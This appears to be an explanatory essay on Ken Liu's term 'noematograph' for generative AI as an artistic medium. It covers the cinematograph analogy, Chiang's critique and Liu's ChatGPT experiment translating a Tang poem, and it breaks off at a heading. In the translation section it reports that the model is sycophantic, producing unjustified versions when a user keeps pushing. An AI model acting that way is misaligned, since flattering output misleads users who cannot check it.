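# Ken Liu's "noematograph": generative AI as a new artistic medium

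## What a noematograph is and how Liu came to the idea

"Noematograph" is the novelist Ken Liu's word for generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound on request. Liu modelled the word on "cinematograph", the name of the combined film camera and projector that the Lumière brothers showed to a paying audience in Paris in 1895. Liu thinks generative AI captures points of view and plays them back, much as the cinematograph captured movement and projected it onto a screen. He expects artists to make a new medium out of generative AI, as earlier artists made cinema out of the camera.

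Liu was born in China in 1976 and has lived in the United States since he was eleven. He writes science fiction and fantasy, including the story "The Paper Menagerie" and the four-volume *Dandelion Dynasty*, and he translated Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* into English. Before he wrote full time, he was a software engineer at Microsoft and at a startup, then a corporate lawyer, then an expert witness in technology lawsuits. He describes this career in *Sci-fi author Ken Liu on his writing, AI, and sentient toasters*, a 2024 radio interview from Illinois Public Media.

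### The claim and the word

Liu made the argument in "The Cinematograph and the Noematograph", an essay that the website Big Think published on April 8, 2025. In *Essays*, an annotated list on his own site, he summarizes it by calling the camera an "actuality-capturing machine" and generative AI a "subjectivity-capturing machine". Actuality here means the experience of being present at something. A subjectivity is a particular point of view, with its assumptions, interests and way of reading.

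Liu does not explain the word in his essay. Nathan Gardels explained it in a November 2025 column for *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. The blog post (Roughly) Daily's *That's the artist's job, really* reproduces the column at length. *Noema* is the ancient Greek word for the content or object of a thought, and the ending, as in "cinematograph", comes from the Greek for writing. A noematograph therefore writes down what somebody thought, much as a cinematograph writes down movement. The act of thinking has a separate Greek word, *noesis*. This distinction suits Liu, who does not claim that the machine thinks as a person does.

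Liu's own explanations of the word are less precise than its etymology. In the podcast interview that Gardels quotes, he says that the machine captures "the content of thought, or subjectivity", as if they were the same, and then adds "the consciousnesses" of the people who made the training material. A thought's content, the point of view from which someone had it, and the consciousness that had it are three different things, and the essay's claim is about the point of view.

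Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are trained to predict text, which helps explain what "capture" could mean. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, usually a word or part of a word. The training process then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make what the author actually wrote a little more probable. After this has been repeated across a vast body of writing, the weights hold many regularities of grammar, fact, tone and argument, such as how a lawyer hedges or how a Romantic poet is likely to describe the moon. To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it replies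 to questions instead of just continuing the text.

Training is the capturing half of Liu's machine, and answering a prompt is the projecting half. The parallel with film is loose in one respect, because a camera records one scene from one position while a model blends millions of writers. A user who wants a particular point of view has to ask for it, and gets a plausible composite. *The Noematograph and Interpreting Complex Ideas*, by yondonfu, is one of the few outside discussions of the term and gives an example that builds on Liu's experiment with a Chinese poem: a reader can ask in the prompt for a translation that presents the poem as a contemporary Chinese reader would see it.

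In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, an interview from May 2026, Liu grants that calling a language model only "a very powerful autocomplete" is technically true, but he says the description means nothing, because one could equally call a human being a compilation of statistical likelihoods. He prefers an image from the French critic Roland Barthes, who described the modern writer as someone playing with the words of everyone who wrote before. Liu sees a language model as that accumulated writing in a form that people can put questions to.

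### Tool and medium

Here, a tool means something that helps people make a kind of thing that already exists, such as a novel, an illustration or a film. A medium has its own genres and language. The camera has been both. It took over portraits and reproductions from people who had made them by hand, and it also made cinema possible, with cuts, montages and reaction shots that the stage could not offer.

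Most arguments about AI and art concern the first use, particularly whether a machine can write a novel or make a film as well as a person can. In Manifold's *Ken Liu* (2025), a podcast interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, Liu called demonstrations of this ability "as boring as the earliest films", in which somebody pointed a camera at a stage play. According to BetaKit's *Award-winning author Ken Liu is not afraid of AI slop* (2026), a report on a talk in Toronto, he is fine with AI writing code but finds the idea of it writing his stories "revolting".

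He does not always keep the two words apart. On Manifold, two months before the essay, he said that AI was "just a tool", then predicted forms of art that could not exist without it. His own summary of the essay calls AI a potential "transformative tool for human artists". The distinction still holds despite the loose wording, because he cares throughout about whether people use the machine to imitate old forms or to find new ones.

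Liu said on ChinaTalk that getting from one to the other will take better controls. At present a user types a prompt and accepts the result, and he sees no craft in that. A photographer can set the exposure, pose the sitter and frame the shot. An artist working with a model would need comparable ways to choose an exact position in its latent space (the internal map on which a model places similar things close together) and to steer the chain of associations that leads to the output. In *a medium that thinks*, the media theorist Lev Manovich describes the same lack from the designer's side. He points out that a model makes countless decisions by itself, which is a serious problem for a book cover or a product advertisement, where the exact place and size of each element matter. He suspects that this is unacceptable in most creative work. Liu expects the shortage of controls to be temporary,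 but the only support he gives is that it was temporary for the camera.

This answer is also in some tension with the one that Gardels quotes, in which Liu expects the new art to resemble a conversation with friends or a shared meal, something people enjoy by taking part. A photographer needs precise controls to make a finished work for others to look at, but it is not obvious that a conversation needs them.

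### How the idea developed

Liu's experiments with text-making programs go back to around 2000. In Uncanny Magazine's *Ken Liu*, an interview about one of his stories, he recalls writing a script that produced scraps of verse, which he used as email signatures. The script used Markov chains, tables of which word tends to follow which, drawn from the poems of Emily Dickinson and Edna St. Vincent Millay. In January 2015 the magazine *Clarkesworld* published his essay "Let's Write a Story Together, MacBook".

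Liu used a real program to help write the story "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know", which he published in *Uncanny* on November 3, 2020. It consists of an obituary for an imaginary AI called WHEEP-3, followed by a list of advice it left to other machines. In the excerpt on Lit Hub, WHEEP-3 is a critic of machine learning and also generates thousands of "seeds", long strings of almost sensible words.

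Liu told Uncanny Magazine that he wrote the story after the pandemic had left him unable to write fiction for months. With two weeks to go before a deadline, he gave himself a one-week crash course and built a small neural network, robo_ken, with Google's TensorFlow software. He trained it for about five days on only his own fiction, using everything he had ever written, partly because, as a lawyer, he wanted no doubt about the copyright. The network worked letter by letter, with no concept of words or fictional characters. He gave it prompts such as "winter" and "hope", and was disappointed at first by the mostly incoherent results. Then he noticed that the most coherent sentences sounded like slightly twisted advice, which gave him the idea of using a list. About 10% of the final text came from robo_ken, most of it in the list. One line he left unchanged was "I never expected to sell my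 rational numbers." The story attributes the gibberish seeds to the machine, but Liu wrote them himself by studying the patterns in robo_ken's output and exaggerating them.

Liu said of the output, "Robo_ken was me, but it was also saying something new." He recognised his own themes and diction, jumbled and recombined. This description matters for his later theory because it is already close to the idea that a network trained on someone's writing records something of the writer. The episode is weak evidence for that idea, since Liu himself judged the resemblance and picked and edited the lines that readers saw.

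By 2024 the camera was central to his thinking. On April 11, 2024, he gave a lecture at Stanford called "The Artistic Machine". According to the announcement, Stanford Symbolic Systems Program's *SSP Distinguished Speaker Lecture* (2024), it was to offer a framework for thinking about AI in art based on the camera's impact in the nineteenth century. The same year he spoke at the public library in Champaign, Illinois, on "Crafting Time: Art in the Age of AI". In an interview with Illinois Public Media about the talk, he placed AI in a line of copying machines. The printing press copied what scribes had copied by hand, and the camera copied pictures that engravers had turned into printing plates. Each time, he argued, the art split in two. The machine took over one part and turned it into a new way of making meaning, such as the printed book, while people put more effort into the part they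 did better. He also guessed that AI might add, for instance, a story with so many characters and plot lines that a reader could take it in only as large patterns, with a machine's help.

The idea of capture is missing in 2024. A copying machine reproduces something that already exists, such as a page or a painting. In the 2025 essay, Liu compares AI to a film camera, which records something that no earlier device could hold and plays it back for people to cut and rearrange. The new word, "noematograph", marks that step and names subjectivity as a raw material for artists to work with. Liu can therefore claim more than that AI will disturb the arts as printing and photography did.

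Liu has used the word sparingly. The Stanford announcement, the Champaign interview and the Manifold conversation of February 2025 all make the camera comparison without it. The word first appears in the April 2025 essay, and appears again that autumn, while he was promoting his novel *All That We See or Seem*. The episode notes for The Existential Hope Podcast's *Ken Liu on What AI Reveals About Humanity* (2025), from October, describe it as "AI as a camera for thought". It is misspelled "Noematagraph" in the notes for Berggruen Institute's *When the Machine Becomes the Medium* (2025), the November episode of the podcast *Futurology* that prompted Gardels's column. Liu does not use the word in the long ChinaTalk interview of May 2026, where he calls neural networks "a camera for decisions" in connection with the personal AIs of his novel.

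Few other people have adopted the term. The podcast and the column that did most to spread it come from the same institute, and yondonfu broadens it to mean a tool for questioning any complex idea. In Liu's thinking, the comparison with the camera is much better established than the name.

### What the essay sets aside, and the danger Liu sees

In the essay's second note, Liu sets aside the harms of AI and the question of whether machines could be conscious. His thesis doesn't depend on machines being conscious, since a film camera records without seeing anything. He discusses both subjects in interviews.

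Liu said on Manifold that he saw no obstacle in principle to a thinking machine, though he doubted that language models were the way to one, and that he would love to read a novel by a sentient toaster. At that time he thought it uninteresting to argue over whether existing systems were intelligent. Fifteen months later, on ChinaTalk, he said that the models are "clearly intelligent" but not conscious, and that he finds it strange that intelligence can exist without consciousness.

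In the same interview, Liu says the real danger is that people will treat other people as machines, rather than the common worry that machines will replace people. The assembly line gave each worker one motion to repeat and left no room for judgment, and call centres did the same to conversation. Call centre staff have to follow a script and suppress ordinary sympathy until they are, in effect, working as language models, which makes it easy for an actual language model to replace them. In his view, the damage was done before the software arrived. Liu returns to the example in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), a conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*, where he says that a customer service worker was a respected professional about forty years ago.

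Liu expects the pattern to continue even if platforms learn to filter out bots. Content by real people would then sell for more, and somebody would force real people to produce it. The plot of *All That We See or Seem* draws on the scam compounds of the Thai-Burmese border, where traffickers already do something similar.

Liu therefore thinks that protecting jobs from automation is the wrong goal. He told Manifold that keeping machines out so that people can keep acting like machines is "a terrible answer", and that society should find other ways to give people an income and a purpose. He extends this to the arts, where he expects machines to outcompete people wherever the job is to reproduce a cliché, as in formula romances.

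Liu sketches this history without giving figures, and it fits call centres better than it fits photography, his favourite precedent. On ChinaTalk he calls the engravers whom photography put out of work "great artists". Nobody had first reduced their craft to a script, but the camera still displaced them because it could copy pictures faithfully without them.

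## The comparison with the camera and early cinema

Liu's first argument for a new medium is historical. On December 28, 1895, ten films by the Lumière brothers played to a paying audience in a basement room of the Grand Café in Paris. Each film was 17 metres long and lasted about 50 seconds, according to the Danish Film Institute. The subjects included workers leaving the Lumière factory, blacksmiths, trick riding and delegates arriving at a photography congress. Each film was a single unedited shot from a fixed camera. *Lumiere programme*, a catalogue entry from the Australian museum ACMI for a similar show in London two months later, attributes the films' appeal entirely to the novelty of a moving photograph.

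Liu argues that hardly anyone could have predicted from early film reels what cinema would become, and that it is just as early to judge generative AI. In an interview with The Star, *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means*, he says people may need years or even decades to learn to work with AI as a medium.

### Georges Méliès and the cut

In Liu's telling, Georges Méliès did see more in the films. He was a magician who owned the Théâtre Robert-Houdin, a Paris theatre for stage illusions. He offered the Lumières 10,000 francs for a machine, but they turned him down. He had an obvious business reason to want one, since he already projected lantern slides for his audiences. McGill University's *28 Décembre 1895* pictures him arriving at the screening annoyed at being hurried over for a projection when he had been doing projections for years. Liu thinks Méliès also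 saw that the machine had captured actuality, and that an artist could work with it. A magician had particular reason to notice this, because he could alter a filmed event before anyone saw it.

Liu adds in a note that Méliès saw the films at a private showing the day before the public one, but other accounts differ. Kremer and Quévrain, in their notes on a day of lectures about Méliès, report that the brothers' father, Antoine Lumière, had a photographic studio above the theatre and invited Méliès to the first public show. According to McGill University, he was also there on the 28th. Liu's argument doesn't depend on the date.

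Méliès then bought a projector from Robert Paul, a London maker, and rebuilt it as a camera. He began filming in May 1896, and many of his first films copied the Lumières'. By his own account, his camera jammed one day while he was filming traffic, and in the finished film a bus turned into a hearse. He could now make things vanish or change by stopping the camera, rearranging the scene and starting again. This story may not be true. Edison's company had already used the same trick to film a beheading, and Kremer and Quévrain report a talk by the illusionist Abdul Alafrez, who came to distrust Méliès after finding so much exaggeration in his writings about his stage tricks.

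Méliès's trick depends on hiding a break in the film, but later film-makers got much more out of breaks that the audience could see. Classical critics had asked that a play follow the three unities of one action, in one place, within about a day. A Lumière reel fits all three, since it shows one event from one spot for less than a minute. With a cut, a film-maker can move from a house to the street outside, skip ten years, or alternate between a burglar and the police on their way. Liu credits editing with freeing drama from the unities, which overstates film's role a little, since Shakespeare's plays already crossed seas and skipped years. But a stage play has to make these jumps between scenes, while a film can make them several times a minute in the middle of an action.

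Méliès's career also complicates Liu's low opinion of people who pointed cameras at stage plays. Méliès built his film studio to the same dimensions as his theatre, and his *Cinderella* of 1899 was a series of stage-like scenes. He reached a new form by filming an old one and finding out what else it could do on film. If AI follows the same course, some of the imitation novels and films that bore Liu could be steps towards the new medium.

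Film historians would also correct Liu's starting point. BFI's *In the beginning* explains that the Lumières were not the first to show projected films to a paying audience. In May 1895 a New York company showed a continuous 12-minute boxing match on a machine called the Eidoloscope, which had a wider picture and a higher running speed than the Cinématographe. The Lumière films were short because their machine held only 17 metres of film, a limit other machines did not share. Along with scenes of daily life, their programme included *The Gardener*, a staged joke about a man and his hose, which Maume, in *On this day*, calls the first slapstick on film. These beginnings were still very far from cinema, but closer to it than Liu's version suggests.

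### Engravers, portraits and cheap pictures

Liu uses still photography to show what happens to existing arts when a machine enters their field. In his account, the people it really displaced were the engravers, who turned paintings into printing plates. Daily Tribune's *Ken Liu on art, machines, and the meaning of copying* reports a talk in Singapore in which he compared an engraver to a translator, because the engraver had to interpret the painting in another medium. A photograph of a painting is also an interpretation, he said, but the painter controls it. The engravers were gone "within a generation". Liu makes a similar point about medieval scribes, who decided where to divide words and how to read a sentence as they copied, whereas the printing press fixed one reading and repeated it.

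Photography also made pictures far more common. Liu told ChinaTalk that before photography a person might see a few hundred images in a lifetime, all of them handmade. Good portraits were for the rich and famous, which is why the picture we have of Jane Austen is a rather poor one by her sister. The camera brought portraits to middle-class families and eventually selfies to everybody. Liu says that people now see hundreds of thousands of images a day. That can't be right, since it would take more than one image every second, day and night, but people certainly see far more images than they used to. He calls most of these images slop, and points out that they did not stop people from making or enjoying art. He told The Star that painters responded to photography by making their work less photographic.

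Liu concludes from this history that an art is open to mechanization if its highest ideal is to match an external standard, while an art that grows and interprets will resist it. His own examples fit this rule badly. He describes engravers and scribes as interpreters, which should have protected them, but they lost their work because customers cared more about exact copies and gave up the interpretation without much regret. The rule therefore has to be about what buyers want, regardless of what the craft involves. This is awkward for translators, including Liu, since many readers want a translation to be faithful.

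The work lost to AI so far also includes more than copying. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, cites a survey by the Association of Illustrators in which 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead. An illustrator who works from a brief is not reproducing an original. Liu could reply that the brief is an external standard, but his rule would then cover nearly all commissioned art, not just the crafts that prize fidelity. "Art went on" is a fair summary of what followed photography, but Liu accepts that art's survival did not help the engravers.

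### What the precedent can show

Even if Liu has the history right, it shows only that a crude beginning can lead to a great medium. Liu's argument uses cinema because it succeeded. To judge how likely a crude beginning is to do so, one would also have to count the technologies that people expected to produce a new art but that did not.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offers two less successful precedents than cinema. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he recalls that people in the 1980s and 1990s expected great things of hypertext fiction, in which the reader moves through a story by following links. It never became widely popular, and related forms such as visual novels remain fairly small genres. In an interview with Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025),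 he guesses that generative AI has about as much potential for creative writing as digital scanners have for art, where their use is known as scanography. Both forms have their artists but have had little influence beyond them, an outcome that is easy to overlook when cinema is the only example. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, similarly considers AI art real but not revolutionary.

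Edison and the Lumières were among the people closest to early film, yet they expected moving pictures to be a short-lived novelty, according to the BFI. Their error supports Liu's view that sceptics should not be too sure of themselves, but it is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will develop into an art form as film did.

Liu says that a medium's beginnings give few clues to its future, yet he finds the "seed" of cinema in the first reels. Both statements can hold if the seed is visible only in hindsight. Anyone who knows film comedy will pick out *The Gardener* from the Lumière programme and pass over the film about fishing for goldfish. But people can't use such a seed to decide which present uses of AI to watch. Liu needs some seeds to be visible at the time, because he goes on to look for early signs of the new medium in what people already do with AI. His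 example of somebody who spotted one is Méliès, who tried to buy the Lumières' machine. But a wax museum and a music hall also bid for it, and both offered more. Wanting the machine was evidently no sign of special insight, and the films Méliès made afterwards are why he looks like the one who understood it.

The history better supports a more modest conclusion, which Liu also draws. He told The Star that there should be "less talking and more experimenting", and that the worst thing people could do now is to kill off a medium by never developing it. This argument requires only a reasonable chance that experimenting will lead to something valuable, though it doesn't settle whether that chance justifies the drawbacks.

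### Choices and controls

Chiang's main objection is to the comparison with the camera. He made it seven months before Liu's essay, in reply to commentators in general. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of many choices. The writer of a ten-thousand-word story makes about ten thousand, almost one per word. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program fills in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices or by imitating one writer. Chiang suspects that photography also seemed at first to involve few choices. People then discovered how much a photographer could decide, and anyone can see the difference between an amateur's pictures and a professional's. He does not think a text prompt offers a similar range of choices.

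Chiang allows for one exception. The film director Bennett Miller used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to make twenty pictures that he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. He wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise its results many times, and generated more than a hundred thousand images. Chiang is willing to call someone who works with that much control an artist. But Miller could not get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. Chiang thinks this is because OpenAI wants to sell pictures that take little effort, so it has no reason to support a user who spends months on one.

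Counting choices is a doubtful test because photographs might fail it too. A photographer does not choose the position of each leaf on a tree. Chiang's later version of the argument handles this problem better. He told Erickson that good controls offer as many degrees of freedom as the thing they control, which is why a pilot's yoke moves in more ways than a steering wheel, and that they are predictable to a practised user. Photography passes this test, because a photographer knows how a wider aperture will change the way the leaves look even though she did not arrange them. A short prompt has neither property. Chiang is more pessimistic about prose. He told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he doesn't know what a technology for controlling them better would look like.

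Liu concedes a good deal of this. On ChinaTalk, where he called for finer controls but was not replying to Chiang, he granted that prompting has no craft in it yet. He added that the camera too was uninteresting while it was just a button that set off some chemistry and physics. He and Chiang therefore agree about the prompt, but Liu expects controls to follow because, by his account, people have always learned to practise a craft with the technology that displaced an older one. Chiang doubts that this will happen with generative AI because he thinks it sells by giving people a lot in return for very little.

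The work of Paul Freeman, a Calgary artist, is a small test of this disagreement. In the summer of 2026 the city's public library made him its first "AI Collaborative Artist", after nearly 3,000 people had signed a petition against the post and the mayor had called it a "terrible idea". Freeman wanted to use generative fill, the Photoshop feature that replaces part of a picture according to a prompt, but he found Adobe's version too slow and expensive. According to Heer, who watched him work, he had AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude, write a replacement, although he had never opened a command-line window. He starts with a small image, divides it into four, expands each part and repeats the process, accepting or rejecting the software's variations at each step. According to Calgary Public Library's *Using AI as a Collaborative Tool to Create Artwork*, a finished piece has about a billion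 pixels.

Freeman's software weakens Chiang's point about incentives. A company may have no reason to build demanding tools for a few artists, but an artist who can't program can now get one built. Freeman's aim is also close to Liu's. He told LiveWire Calgary (*Calgary Public Library’s AI artist’s controversial residency draws to a close*, 2026) that a model "always wants to go to the middle", towards stock photos, and that he made the software to push it to the edge.

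Freeman does not have the precise control that Liu describes, though. He chooses among results he could not have predicted, and he welcomes the accidents. He compares himself to a sailor, who can use the wind to get somewhere even though he cannot control it. Lev Manovich's complaint about the decisions a model makes by itself still applies to every part of the picture, but Freeman can accept that because nobody has told him where each insect should go.

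It is also hard to see a new medium in the work so far. In the 1990s Freeman made collages on a photocopier, divided them into a grid and enlarged each piece to fill a wall with the whole image. He enjoyed the flaws that the machine introduced. Heer sees the new works as a clear continuation of those collages. Freeman says that AI is "just paint", and the description seems fair, because AI gives him a better way to make the kind of picture he was already making.

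### Who owns the machine

Liu points out that thousands of independent makers developed film, whereas a few companies may control AI, and that this difference could undermine his comparison.

Film was less open than that suggests. The Lumières refused to sell Méliès their machine because they wanted to keep control of it. Edison "went on to sue everybody not under his control", according to a Museum of Modern Art text on early cinema, and left the business only when antitrust action and other people's artistic ambitions had made it unprofitable. The Eidoloscope was a better machine in several respects, but the BFI says its makers lost to Edison and the Lumières because they lacked money, contacts, organisation and marketing.

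The independents survived because a competent mechanic could build the equipment. Paul had been making pirated copies of Edison's Kinetoscope, a peepshow box for viewing films, before he helped to develop a camera, and Méliès needed only a few months to turn Paul's projector into a camera. An artist today can get an interface written in a summer, as Freeman did, but can't train a leading model to put behind it. As a result, an artist's method can stop working when a company changes its product, as Miller's did with DALL-E. Freeman may avoid this problem because his software runs on his own computer.

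Chiang shares Liu's worry and takes it further. He told Erickson that a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the software equivalent of the electric guitar would demand a royalty on every song. He thinks artists might make good art with such an instrument only if the open-source community could build its own version.

Even in film, the independence that Liu admires did not last for everyone. Kremer and Quévrain report that by 1913 mass production had ended Méliès's way of making films as a craftsman. He later sold toys and sweets from a shop in the Montparnasse railway station.

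## The translation experiment and the claim that AI captures thought

Liu's second argument comes from an experiment he ran in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to translate a four-line poem by Chen Zi'ang, an early Tang dynasty official and poet. The speaker has climbed a tower at Youzhou, near modern Beijing. He sees nobody from the past and nobody still to come, thinks of how vast heaven and earth are, and weeps alone.

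A translator of the Chinese text has a lot to decide. The text has no word for "I". The words for "in front" and "behind" can also mean "earlier" and "later", so the speaker may be looking across a plain or through history. The word for the missing people of the past, *guren*, combines "old" and "person" and doesn't specify who they were.

### From "ancients" to "sages"

ChatGPT first translated the poem literally, calling these people "ancients". When Liu asked for a version closer to how Chinese readers understand the poem, ChatGPT changed "ancients" to "sages of the past".

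The difference comes from Chen's career. He served under Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor in her own name. In 696 he advised the commander of a campaign against the Khitan, a people on the north-eastern frontier. The commander, one of Wu's relatives, ignored his advice and then demoted him. Youzhou lay in the old state of Yan, whose King Zhao had been famous, about a thousand years earlier, for seeking out able men and giving them office. Readers who know this usually take the missing people to be rulers who would have seen Chen's worth, and read the poem partly as a complaint about his superiors. Readers who have only the word "ancients" take it to be about a man's solitude in the long span of time.

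"Sages of the past" recovers some of this by making clear that the missing people mattered for their wisdom. But an English reader still can't tell from it that Chen wanted a patron, so even the better-informed translation leaves out much of his grievance.

The next versions were existentialist, anti-authoritarian and stoic, each with a stated agenda, meaning the assumptions and interpretive choices that shape a translation. The existentialist version could draw on a solitary figure with no company anywhere in time, the anti-authoritarian version on a loyal official whom the powerful have ignored, and the stoic version on a universe so large that one man's disappointment hardly matters. The stoic version is the hardest to write because the poem ends with tears.

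Finally, Liu asked the model for the agenda behind the literal version, which had come without one, and the model gave an answer. Even a literal translation rests on the assumptions that the dictionary meanings of the words are the poem and that the reader can do without knowing about Chen's demotion.

Liu infers that every translation has a point of view. He cites the classicist Emily Wilson, who published an English *Odyssey* in 2017 and says that translators must choose which truths to tell. Because the model can supply one point of view after another, Liu concludes that it has captured subjectivities from its training text and can project them on request.

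The claim about translation is the easier one to accept, and it doesn't depend on a machine. Liu extends it in an interview with Lee (2025), pointing out that people attach private associations to words even within one language, so reading anything involves some translation between general meanings and one's own. ChatGPT made it easier to compare translations. With human translators, a reader would have to find several published versions and work out each translator's aims from prefaces and notes.

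### What one poem can show

Liu says he came away with a richer reading of the poem. That is a real result, but it concerns one reader, a professional translator who knows both languages and edited the output before publishing it. The poem is also among the best known in Chinese, with much commentary for a model to learn from. ChatGPT may have been repeating the standard interpretation when it wrote "sages of the past", so an obscure poem would have been a harder test.

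Liu's expertise matters even more because, as he warns in a note, the model is sycophantic. If the user keeps pushing, it will produce versions that nothing in the poem can justify, so the number of versions is not evidence of insight. Someone has to know enough to reject the bad ones, and a reader without Chinese, who would gain most from the exercise, is the least able to do so.

A stated agenda can shape a translation if it is already in the conversation when the model starts translating. The agenda for the literal version came afterwards, so it can't have shaped that translation. The model had no memory of its motives to consult, and instead wrote a plausible account of what such a translation takes for granted. A critic does much the same with the work of a dead translator, and may well be right about the words on the page. Liu's reader can use the account as criticism of the translation,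 but not as evidence of why the model translated as it did.

Liu gave another example on a panel in March 2026 (PEN America, 2026). He asked the audience to imagine an AI translation of the scene in the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus and Telemachus kill the enslaved women who have slept with Penelope's suitors. Because the model has learned from earlier translations, Liu expected it to avoid the word "rape", which Wilson had used. Readers could then compare the AI version with Homer's Greek and notice a bias in how people have written about the scene.

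In the essay, the model supplied alternatives to the obvious reading of Chen's poem, whereas in the *Odyssey* example it supplies the obvious reading and a human translator provides the alternative. The journalist Karen Hao, who was on the same panel, argued that a model would never have made Wilson's choice, because the choice depended on moral progress and a model can only draw on the past. Liu agreed, adding that he teaches his students to invent a language for the stories only they can tell, and that a language model is built to do the opposite.

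Hao's "never" may be too strong. Feminist criticism of Homer existed before 2017, and a user who asked for a feminist translation might have got something like Wilson's wording from a model that had never seen it. But the user would have had to think of asking. Existentialism, stoicism and opposition to authority have all been written about at length, so we can learn little from the experiment about points of view that nobody has yet written down.

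### Consciousness, echo and composite

Liu's statements about what the machine captures are hard to reconcile. In a remark that (Roughly) Daily quotes, he spoke of captured "consciousnesses". Six months later he told ChinaTalk that models have intelligence "completely divorced from consciousness, from will, from intention, from subjectivity". He also said that people had trained models on his interviews and asked for his opinion of the results, which was "This is garbage. This sounds nothing like me."

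Part of the conflict comes from the word "subjectivity", which can mean a point of view or the inner life of whoever has it. The essay's argument depends only on the first meaning, so the ChinaTalk remark doesn't contradict it.

The remark about consciousnesses is harder to defend. Liu was more careful in an interview that The Star published the same month, where he said that language models work solely with symbols and that what people sense in them may be "an echo of embodied human intentionality and imagination". On ChinaTalk he borrowed a similar image from the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, for whom the words of sages are only the footprints that wisdom leaves behind. Words can reveal a good deal about wisdom without being wisdom themselves. This seems to be Liu's considered view, and "consciousnesses" was probably a loose choice of word in conversation.

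That leaves the bad imitations of Liu. If a model can capture a stoic, why can't it capture him?

These are probably two different claims, because a model may manage a crude composite of many viewpoints and still fail to copy one person faithfully. A stoic is a type. Thousands of people have written as stoics or about them, and a model can blend their habits into something most readers will recognise. Liu is a particular person with a much smaller body of work, and he can object that he would have put something differently, which no one can do on behalf of a type.

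Liu seems to have held both views at once, so he was not backing away from an earlier claim in the ChinaTalk interview. The October 2025 notes to The Existential Hope Podcast list the noematograph separately from the "egolet", the word for an AI that copies one person in his novel *All That We See or Seem*, which was already out by then. *To Look Inside Sealed Boxes* (2026), a review, quotes the novel at length, including a passage in which the narrator looks back on early generative AI and calls its productions "caricatures of the masters they imitated".

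This reconciliation leaves a problem with the word "capturing", which suggests an original that may not exist. The Lumières filmed real workers leaving a real factory, but nobody may ever have had the stoic thoughts about Chen Zi'ang that ChatGPT produced. "Projecting" a point of view is a fair description of what the model did, which was to put those thoughts together from what other people had thought about other subjects.

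A student project that Liu described on Manifold comes closer to capture in the ordinary sense. Some of his students trained one language model on CNN transcripts and another on Fox News transcripts. Each model represents every word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which fixes the word's position on an internal map. The students traced a path from "Mexico" to "America" on both maps to compare the words along the way. Because the transcripts come from known sources with known differences, someone could check whether a difference between the maps reflects a difference between the channels. Any outlook captured this way would still belong to a whole newsroom, with its guests and advertisers. Liu valued the project as art and gave no examples of the words the students found.

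ChatGPT's stoic version can't be checked this way, because nobody can say which texts it came from. One could instead mix it with translations by people who hold stoic views and ask readers who know the field to tell them apart. If they couldn't, that would show only that the model can pass for someone with stoic views, but the weaker claim requires no more than that.

### The unsaid and the camera for decisions

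Liu blames the failed imitations on missing evidence. He told ChinaTalk that for everything he says, there are ten things he has decided not to say. A model given only his published words has no record of those decisions, so it produces sentences he would have rejected. He made a similar point to Lee, saying that what an artist leaves out matters as much as what she puts in, and gave the example of a teenager who notices that a friend has not "liked" a post.

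Here he describes neural networks as "a camera for decisions". He says that copying a painter would require training a network on the whole process of painting, including why the painter chose one stroke over another, which strokes the painter covered up, and which part of the picture came first. In the novel, an egolet learns from this kind of record. *To Look Inside Sealed Boxes* defines an artist as "someone who knows how to say no to many things", and style as the way the artist decides.

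Liu's heroine, the hacker Julia Z, has an egolet called Talos, which she built herself and runs on her own hardware. Most people in her world subscribe to a personal AI from a company that runs it and keeps its data. Talking to Talos feels to Julia like talking to herself at different periods of her life, and she uses it to examine and criticise her own thinking. Liu thinks an egolet can be accurate only if its user controls it, because it needs the things a person has kept from the public, and he thinks nobody would give those to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. He therefore expects that personal assistants from such companies "will never amount to anything" as copies of their users.

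That prediction looks too confident. People already tell chatbots things they would never publish, and Liu himself complains on ChinaTalk that users give AI companies their email and calendars for convenience.

His account of the unsaid also oversimplifies what a model can learn from published work. Training makes some continuations less probable and others more probable. If a novelist has published a million words without using an exclamation mark, a model trained on them will rarely produce one. But the model can't distinguish a phrase the novelist rejected from one that never occurred to her, and the less she has written, the less an absence means. Liu had met this problem with robo_ken, the small network he trained on his own fiction. In NPR's *AI is contentious among authors* (2024), he said he had known the attempt would fail because no single writer produces enough words.

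Chatbots also learn many refusals from the ratings that developers use in the later stage of training, but in a commercial model these reflect the judgment of the company and its raters. When somebody gives such a model Liu's interviews and asks it to be Liu, it combines his published sentences with other people's sense of what to leave out. That may be part of why he doesn't recognise himself in the results.

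Recording a writer's drafts would help with some of this, because the log would contain the paragraphs she tried and cut, which published books lack. It would not contain the sentences she rejected before typing them, which probably make up most of Liu's ten unsaid things. It would also record that she cut a paragraph, but not why. An egolet could learn to predict her cuts and still be wrong about her reasons, and its predictions would fail as soon as she faced a new kind of decision. So far, egolets that work as Liu describes exist only in his novel.

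The camera for decisions gives the machine a different purpose. In the essay, the noematograph offers a reader many points of view, none of which needs to belong to anyone, whereas Talos offers Julia a single point of view that is worthless unless it is hers. The experiment with Chen's poem is evidence only for a machine that offers many points of view. But the experiment also involved the kind of decisions Liu cares about, because he himself had to decide when to stop asking and which versions to throw away.

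### Barthes and the missing author

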